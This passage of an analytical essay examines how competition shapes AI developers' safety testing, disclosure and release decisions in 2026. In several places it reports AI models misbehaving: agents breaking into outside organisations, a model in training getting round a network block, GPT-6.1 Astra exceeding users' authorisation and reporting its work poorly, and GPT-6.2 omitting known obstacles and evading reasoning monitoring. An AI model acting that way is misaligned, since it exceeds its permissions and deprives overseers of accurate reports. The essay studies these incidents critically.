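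The model's percentages are no guide to any actual company because the model leaves out too much. It has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release several AI models a year and can earn money without being first. A company that releases a harmful AI model may also lose customers and lawsuits before the next race. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but some real safety work also improves the product, since an agent that doesn't delete the wrong files is easier to sell. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, which a real developer can't learn from its tests.

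The role of µ carries over to real releases. When µ is high, differences in ability matter much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. A developer with a year's lead can spend a week on testing and still be first, but if several developers are within a few weeks of each other, that week may decide who releases first.

### How long testers get

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. It squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, which may be the week that Florida's lawsuit complains about. A member of the team responsible said this was long enough to complete the tests, but the company was rethinking how it did them. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners,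 but acknowledged the launch had been stressful.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to test o3 before its planned launch, while GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later, it made a similar case in a new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, with less training each time, so it needs tests that can keep up. It therefore runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. If these leave doubts, an internal committee can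 ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a study in a biology laboratory.

This reply is partly convincing. The number of days is a poor measure of testing, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Less testing may also be reasonable if a model is only a small step beyond the last one. But automation mostly speeds up tests that already exist. It can't do much to shorten a laboratory study with human volunteers, and it may not help people notice a danger they weren't looking for, which can take two months, as it did with GPT-4.

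Outside evaluators report longer testing periods than the shortest ones described in the press. METR had about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini before their release and about four weeks with GPT-5. It still described its work on o3 as relatively quick and said it had used only simple scaffolds. Developers can give different testers access at different times, so these reports don't contradict the Financial Times. Apollo will have much longer, with four months inside OpenAI.

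By July 2026, the pressure on outside testers seems to have grown. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't name these testers or the models, so it's hard to tell how common this is.

Extra days are also less useful if evaluators can't use the model much. Axios reports that evaluators often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach a cap on its use. Suppose the cap allowed an evaluator 500 long tasks a day, or 2,500 trials in five days and 10,000 in twenty. If the model never failed in these trials, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.12% after five days and 0.03% after twenty. Unlike the evaluator, the developer can complete more trials a day by running more copies of the model at once.

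Harder tests also cost more to build. Someone asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which a model has to find and exploit serious, unpublished security holes. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such holes for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. One AI company dismissed this and told him its model could look for new holes on the open internet, which would have meant testing a hacking model on other people's systems.

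Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks the short periods, limited access and high costs all have the same cause. Developers give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Huo also describes a lopsided relationship, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest. This explanation doesn't depend on competition, since a company with no rivals could be just as reluctant to give outsiders time and computing power.

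Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside evaluators should test models earlier, during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. This would also reduce the conflict between testing and the launch date, though evaluators would still need to repeat some tests on the final version.

### Rules that depend on competitors

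OpenAI and Anthropic both address competition in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's has two thresholds for dangerous capability, High and Critical. If another developer releases a model that reaches either one without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

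Another part of the framework mentions rivals without these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that can ask for deep dives, decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk other companies' models already create. So a rival's release could affect an ordinary decision without OpenAI formally using the clause.

Anthropic loosened its commitment to halt dangerous models in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 policy had committed it to halt any model that tests showed had crossed certain risk thresholds. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* describes the new rule in two ways. In one, Anthropic won't stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one. In the other, it won't pause if it believes it has no lead over its competitors.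 The second is broader, because a company can lose its lead before any competitor releases a dangerous model. Anthropic said that government policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, while federal action on safety had been slow.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a careless company already sells a model that helps people make biological weapons, attackers can use that one, and stricter filters at OpenAI will mostly inconvenience honest biologists. If only careful developers stop, the most capable models will come from those who care least about safety. It is also possible that no company would keep a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do, and if so, it is better for the public to know that.

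Every company can use the same argument. If ten developers each weaken their safeguards because doing so adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, each may be right that its own contribution is small, but together they add one percentage point. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer doesn't help much if that developer has almost no safeguards. Outsiders can rarely inspect a rival's filters and monitoring, so a company under pressure could easily persuade itself that the rival is careless.

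Anthropic's rule also resembles the race model's prediction for teams that know each other's capabilities, where the leader is careful only in proportion to its lead. The rule is much milder than that prediction, because Anthropic still promises industry-leading safety standards and gives up only its commitment to pause. But the new rule drops that commitment when rivals are close behind, which is when it would matter most.

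OpenAI's clause may not last. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A companion document from May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, deals with the European Union's AI Act and leaves the older framework in force. No replacement seems to have appeared by November, when OpenAI still used the High and Critical thresholds to assess GPT-6.2. The Financial Times reported that the company dissolved its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work among other teams. It is too early to say whether this will weaken the assessment of severe risks or spread responsibility for them more widely.

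### When developers stopped

In 2026, OpenAI held back work four times, which is hard to square with the idea that competition always wins.

| 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Work on its coming Astra model that didn't meet new security rules | Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking | Launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
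| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | The large run began again on 28 August |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training got round a network block | Training resumed |
| 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its instructions and reported its work poorly | GPT-6.2 in November |

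The first pause followed a rule already in OpenAI's framework: if a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't yet rule out that Astra had reached that level, and that it stopped only the Astra work that didn't meet the new security requirements.

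The new standards delayed research and added significant costs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the extra monitoring raised the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that staff could not continue their work until it met the requirements, however long that took.

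OpenAI's motives for the pauses are harder to separate. Its agents had just broken into another company, so OpenAI had good reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity as well as a worse attack. An agent that can escape from a test environment might also damage OpenAI's own systems. Safety, security, liability and reputation all gave OpenAI reason to pause in August, so the pauses are weak evidence of what it would do if only safety were at stake.

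Pauses in training may not have delayed a product. A pause slows later models, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after first saying that the model might be Critical. OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's hacking skills before release. If these testers started only after that announcement, they had at most 27 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical on 1 September, and the first customers had it two days later. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that safety had to become the company's top priority at this level of capability, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

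GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on how it reported its work to them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports that Jain sees a trade-off. A model that stops at every obstacle stays within its instructions but looks lazy. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, so some customers would probably have preferred it.

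Safety is the simplest explanation for the decision, but OpenAI also had commercial and reputational reasons for caution. An agent that exceeds its authority is a poor product. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. However, the Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and a company acting mainly for publicity would more likely have announced it itself.

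A developer could shelve one model and soon release another with the same faults. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision on GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the card's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This fault is close to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1.

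OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so it may be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect. Without the scores for GPT-6.1 and the level OpenAI required, nobody outside the company can tell whether the delay fixed the problem or the company accepted more of it the second time. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. thezvi takes the similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The day after the card appeared, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company's new requirements were slowing its releases.

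Other developers held back work too. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had gained access to outside organisations during tests, so this looks mainly like a security measure. There is no sign that it delayed a release. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was also suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself.

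### Would common rules give testers more time?

If every developer had to wait the same number of weeks, none would lose customers to the others by waiting. The White House's framework for hacking tests, which Stanciuc traces to an executive order of 2 June 2026, doesn't prevent such losses because it is voluntary, and a developer that expects the tests to take too long can decline to take part.

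It is unclear how long evaluators will get under the framework. Automated hacking tests might need only days, but people would need longer to study a surprising result or to retest a model after a fix. The framework also does not help with tests for other dangers, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI gave that danger as its reason for withholding GPT-6.1. In the September accord, six companies promised to monitor whether their models follow human intentions and to work with an independent evaluator, but these promises were also voluntary.

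On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common limits that would require developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, so that careful companies don't end up at a commercial disadvantage. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI pointed to its own September pause, which it said had made it lose ground to competitors. A market leader may also like rules that slow the companies behind it. Still, the race model supports the proposal, since agreements are one possible way for teams to escape a race that none of them can safely leave on its own.

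### Cause or coincidence?

Anthropic's policy change is the clearest evidence that competition causes developers to loosen their safety commitments, because the company gave competition as a reason. But the change was to a written rule, and it doesn't show that Anthropic has since released a model it would otherwise have held back. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of its own clause.

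The evidence about GPT-4o bears more directly on an actual release. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date, staff said they felt rushed, and the model launched the day before Google's annual developer conference. If internal messages confirm the Raine family's claim that Sam Altman was trying to beat Google, they would be direct evidence that competition shortened the testing. Until then, the timing is suggestive, but companies set launch dates for many reasons, including investors and marketing.

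The general fall in testing time is weaker evidence of competition's effect, because developers were also automating their tests and releasing smaller updates more often as competition grew. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, say that the race leads companies to put quick deployment ahead of careful evaluation. This is plausible, but they argue from the companies' incentives and don't measure the effect. Measuring it would require the dates on which testers got access to many models, to check whether testing periods were shorter when a rival was about to launch. Developers don't routinely publish those dates.

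The pauses show that a developer can stop even when its rivals are close. But most followed a public embarrassment or a serious security breach, when the downside of continuing was unusually obvious. Competition probably does more damage in less dramatic cases, such as when a tester is uneasy about a model and would need another week to find out why.

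## What decides whether a known problem is disclosed, fixed or accepted?

Whether a known problem is disclosed, fixed or accepted depends mostly on the developer's own judgement. Once testers have found a fault in a model, the developer has to decide how serious it is, what to do about it, whether the remaining risk is acceptable and how much to tell the public. Developers have written policies for these decisions, but the policies leave a lot to their discretion, and the company applying a policy usually wrote it and wants to sell the model.

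### From a finding to a release

In April 2026, Anthropic found that its filters against biological weapons hadn't been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article, about 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations there over eleven months. A setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had switched off both the filters and the logging, so no monitoring system recorded the traffic. Although the fault was in a safeguard rather than a model, Anthropic had to decide whether to disclose, fix or accept it, as it would with a bad test result.

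To find out how serious the problem was, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Reviewers read 62 closely, and Anthropic reported no clear malicious use. This makes widespread abuse unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a single serious case, which Sonnet 5 could have missed. A single case matters because one good answer about a weapon may be enough to cause serious harm.

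A severity rating also depends on what the company thinks caused the problem. After Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The diagnosis largely decides the remedy, because a company would improve the test environment if the test was misconfigured but retrain the model if it was misaligned. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled this better.

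The next decision is what safeguard to add. In the same exchange, Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, when stronger protections against hacking were ready. He thinks the company lost much of its lead by waiting. He also admits that the biology filters block a significant amount of harmless work, because Anthropic wants almost no dangerous requests to get through.

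Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a million biology requests include ten dangerous ones. A loose filter stops nine of the ten and blocks 10,000 harmless requests. A strict filter stops 9.9 on average and blocks 50,000 harmless requests. The strict filter prevents about one more dangerous answer per million requests, but it refuses 40,000 more harmless ones. Testers can measure these effects, but somebody else has to decide whether the added protection justifies the extra refusals.

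Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight main claims about misalignment to argue that this risk is low. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that if it did exist, the company's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75%, which leaves a risk of 1% × 25% = 0.25%. Another might read them as 5% and 55%, which leaves 5% × 45% = 2.25%. Both readers would accept the argument as written, but their estimates of the risk would differ by a factor of nine.

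Someone then has to sign off on the decision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that large advances in capability can be vetoed by senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. He also stresses that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the people who hold the vetoes. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can reverse their decision. At both companies, everyone with a vote has some duty to the company.

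Anthropic disclosed the filter failure on 14 August, about four months after finding it. Its previous risk report, published in February while the filters were off, did not treat the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers the failure the most serious matter in the August report, although most of the press led with a change in the misalignment rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the company with volunteering alarming information.

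### When a test can't rule a danger out

When a model fails a hard test, its developer has a fairly simple argument for release. Once models pass, the developer needs a different argument, as has happened with AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because models were scoring near the maximum on the best task-based tests. Anthropic now relies more on measurements of its own progress and on staff's opinions of the models, which are harder for an outsider to check than a score.

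Decisions about biological safeguards depend partly on what a developer does when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 put the model below the CB-2 threshold, a judgement Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty", and the company kept its existing biological safeguards. In 2025, by contrast, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. Both choices are defensible, particularly since Anthropic's filters were already strict. But a rule that requires developers to act unless they are confident a model is safe will stop far more models than one that requires them to act if they think it is dangerous, even if the evidence is identical.

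A company can also change the threshold. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* reports that the biological threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers but now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human experts. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research in the same report. There is a good case for the new biological wording, since almost any capable model might "significantly help" somebody, and Anthropic thinks that rare expertise is what limits the development of new weapons. However, a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it will look as if it is avoiding the consequences, whether or not it is. It could reduce much of this suspicion by judging its next few models under both versions and publishing both results.

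### Did Claude Mythos 5.2 cross the AI research threshold?

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research leaves people less time to find and fix faults before the next model arrives. In assessing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic asked whether the model could substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, and whether it caused a "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Either would reach the threshold. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post about the August report, quotes the measure of such an acceleration as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

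In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. METR supported that judgment on substitution. It thought an early version was unlikely to be able to fully automate the company's research, but said it was uncertain. The early version solved a clear majority of a set of unpublished research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work.

Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally had not doubled the speed of its overall AI research. The card's estimate of the speed-up was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. The card also listed limitations that still hold the model back. Anthropic reported that its recent progress, which it had previously described as a one-off jump, now looked like a lasting change of pace.

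METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had appeared a few days earlier. METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before on an index combining many benchmark scores, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's broader conclusion that the true figure could also be closer to 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the recent acceleration, though other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

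METR also looked at self-reports from staff, in which users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That can be consistent with a factor of 1.9. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.85. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, so these reports are the weakest part of the evidence.

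thezvi objects that an estimate with an upper limit of 2.28 can't support a confident claim to be under 2. When Anthropic refitted its estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. He finds the listed limitations unconvincing, since none of them looks hard to overcome. His argument is strong if the policy requires confidence. If it requires only a best guess, 1.88 is under 2 and Anthropic was right.

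However, 1.88 isn't quite the number that the threshold asks for. It counts all of the acceleration, including whatever AI didn't cause, which makes it too high. It also compares the present with a period when Anthropic's staff were already using AI, instead of with the time before, which makes it too low. Let R be the measured speed-up, f the share of the extra speed that came from AI, and b the factor by which AI had already sped up research in the comparison period. The speed-up that AI has caused since before anyone used it is then roughly

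b × [1 + f × (R − 1)]

With R = 1.88, f = 70% and b = 1.1, this comes to 1.1 × 1.616 = 1.78. If AI had already made research 25% faster in the comparison period, it comes to 2.02. Nobody has published good estimates of f or b, so we can't tell from public evidence whether the company's figure is above or below 2.

Some people at METR lean towards thezvi's view. Ajeya Cotra, who works there and was commenting on her colleagues' report, said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had done so, and Mythos 5.2 is stronger than the models on sale then. But METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so a model can cross it without being about to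 cause a disaster.

The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Its policy applies when the company "observes or expects" a certain acceleration, and Anthropic said it expected this of future models but had not observed it in current ones. The card and the S-1 don't contradict each other, but the card alone gave a more reassuring picture than the S-1. Investors can sue if an S-1 leaves out something important, which gives a company a good reason to be thorough there.

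Whether Mythos 5.2 itself counts is still disputed. Based on the published figures, Anthropic's "no" is a reasonable guess about a close call, and the company should have described it that way. In early November, Anthropic promised a report on where it stands against its policy. The report would be most useful if it included f, b and the level of doubt at which the company would act.

### What developers have published

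The Mythos 5.2 dispute is possible only because Anthropic published a card that included numbers. Other developers have sometimes published such cards late or not at all.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that it didn't need one because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a card on 20 August. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had test results for weeks before it published any.

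In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies, from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Arab48, citing Reuters, reports that the researchers found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine releases had results available by launch. The researchers counted a document only if it gave a figure or a substantive finding about a particular model, for instance on harmful answers or resistance to jailbreaks. They did not count general statements that a company had tested for safety.

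The 3.6% probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the researchers didn't count a main model's results for its other sizes and versions. If a company tests one model thoroughly and releases it in eight sizes, seven of the releases count as having no results. SemiAnalysis warns against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and count versions differently. It also says that finding no result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek, for example, says it carries out safety evaluations and attacks its own models.

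If a developer doesn't publish a test result, customers can't rely on the test, and the developer has one less reason to test well. But disclosure can make a careful company look worse than a secretive one. Anthropic got bad headlines for the filter failure, while a competitor with the same fault and no risk report would have got none.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

External evaluators could fill some of these gaps, but they usually see a developer's private information on conditions that the developer sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, reviewed Anthropic's misalignment assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. The reviewers say that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made only minor changes after seeing its comments and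 didn't change any conclusions. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

When a company could veto a review but doesn't, that is reassuring about that review. It is weaker evidence about reviews in general, because reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft without being asked, and the public would never hear of a blocked review.

The terms were different for METR's report on acceleration. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe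 its estimates. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it points out, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a legitimate reason to withhold details, and there are others. A description of how a model helped with a pathogen might help an attacker, a security hole can do more damage if a company announces it before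 fixing it, and published test questions end up in the next model's training data. Conversations may also contain users' secrets.

But a company can give the same reasons for hiding something embarrassing. METR's right to say whether its conclusions depend on redacted evidence partly addresses this, because readers at least learn how much they are taking on trust. It would also help to show the full version to someone who can keep it confidential. thezvi, for instance, wants Congress to demand METR's unredacted report.

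Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge the honesty of the company's August report. Mythos 5 wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but publishing its criticism was better than leaving the omission undisclosed.

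### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to security experts quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. OpenAI promised the same, and its November agreements with four organisations partly fulfil that promise. METR's report on acceleration doesn't show how well the arrangement works, because McCandlish says that project was separate and began earlier.

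In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can work as a check at all, arguing that it has too few people, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away and isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

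The embedded team's lack of authority seems the most serious objection. A bank can't dismiss its examiners when they become inconvenient, and their regulator can fine it. Six people inside Anthropic can notice things that a visitor would miss, and some companies behave better when somebody is watching, but the team can't stop a release. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, adds that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. It would be a good sign if Anthropic let the team publish a report that embarrassed the company.

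### Getting used to warning signs

Even an honest company can gradually come to accept a risk it would once have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them, but it did on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When rings were damaged again, they compared the new damage with what they had already accepted. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA challenged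 the evidence.

Vaughan argued that people mostly followed the rules. They held reviews and documented each decision, and every safe flight seemed to confirm that they had been right. But the 24 safe flights proved little, because by the rule of three, a perfect record over that many flights is compatible with a failure rate of about 12%.

Accepting a risk isn't normalisation in itself, since no useful product is free of risk. It is more likely to be normalisation if nobody wrote down beforehand what result would be unacceptable, or if a repeated fault leads only to a note that it has happened before, not to an investigation. It is also more likely if the risk rating never goes up, or if people who object can't delay a release.

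Anthropic's record gives mixed evidence on whether the company is getting used to known problems. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also said that the filter failure made other unknown problems more likely. But according to Mythos 5's review of the report, one of the company's mechanisms for excluding data had failed repeatedly.

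The way Anthropic updates its case for each model also carries some risk. For Mythos 5.2, it described only what had changed since the previous assessment. The model had become better at acting covertly, which weakened several claims, but Anthropic said its conclusions had more support than they needed. thezvi accepts this for now but worries that the company will keep dismissing small changes until the original argument no longer holds. Anthropic could easily guard against this by stating how many of its eight claims could fail before the conclusion did, and holding every later model to that limit.

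OpenAI's case is harder to judge from outside because the company hasn't published the standard it used. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2 with a similar fault. If OpenAI had a written standard that GPT-6.2 met and GPT-6.1 did not, releasing GPT-6.2 was an ordinary decision to accept a smaller risk. If it relaxed the standard between the two, the release would fit what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

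David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his argument that people need to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. His account may not be balanced, since he left in protest, but he saw how test results became published text, which very few outsiders have seen.

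### What the law requires

Until recently, publishing any of this was voluntary. Laws now require some of it, mainly from the largest developers.

| Rules | To the public | To the authorities | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises risk assessments and outside evaluators' part in them | Regular summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
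| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Information about safety protocols | Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk | The framework and a detailed report on each model, normally before release | An initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give regulators much more information than they give the public, whereas California's SB 53 requires developers to publish more of it on their websites. A developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. It can be fined up to $1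 million per violation.

The filter failure probably would not have counted as a serious incident in California. SB 53 limits that category to events such as injuries, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic found no harm from the failure but chose to tell the public about it.

SB 53 also makes developers follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them write those frameworks themselves. Anthropic has a legal compliance framework separate from its scaling policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that the compliance framework is weaker than the scaling policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

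The law would not easily settle an argument like the one over Mythos 5.2 either. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because 68 of 100 refits were below 2, Anthropic could probably claim that exception even if its judgement turns out to be wrong.

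## What can staged release, monitoring and withdrawal do that testing cannot?

Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal can limit how many people a missed fault reaches. A developer that releases a model in steps can watch real use while there are still few users, and can stop if a problem appears, including one no tester had thought of. This works only if somebody notices the harm while the developer can still stop it. Staged release also cannot prevent harm that happens before the first step, as happened in July 2026.

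Staged release is older than chatbots like ChatGPT. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. It published the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This lack of evidence was weak reassurance, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them.

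### Release in steps

Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that there are many types and degrees of deployment. A model may go through some or all of these steps:

| Step | What the developer can learn | Who bears the risk | What the developer can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | How the model handles weeks of real work | Staff, and anyone the company's systems can reach | It can stop all use, but thieves could still steal the weights |
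| Limited access | What outsiders do with the model | Chosen customers and the people they serve | It can cut off or warn each customer |
| General access | Rare failures, unexpected uses and attacks | Anyone | It can switch the model off, but can't take back answers |
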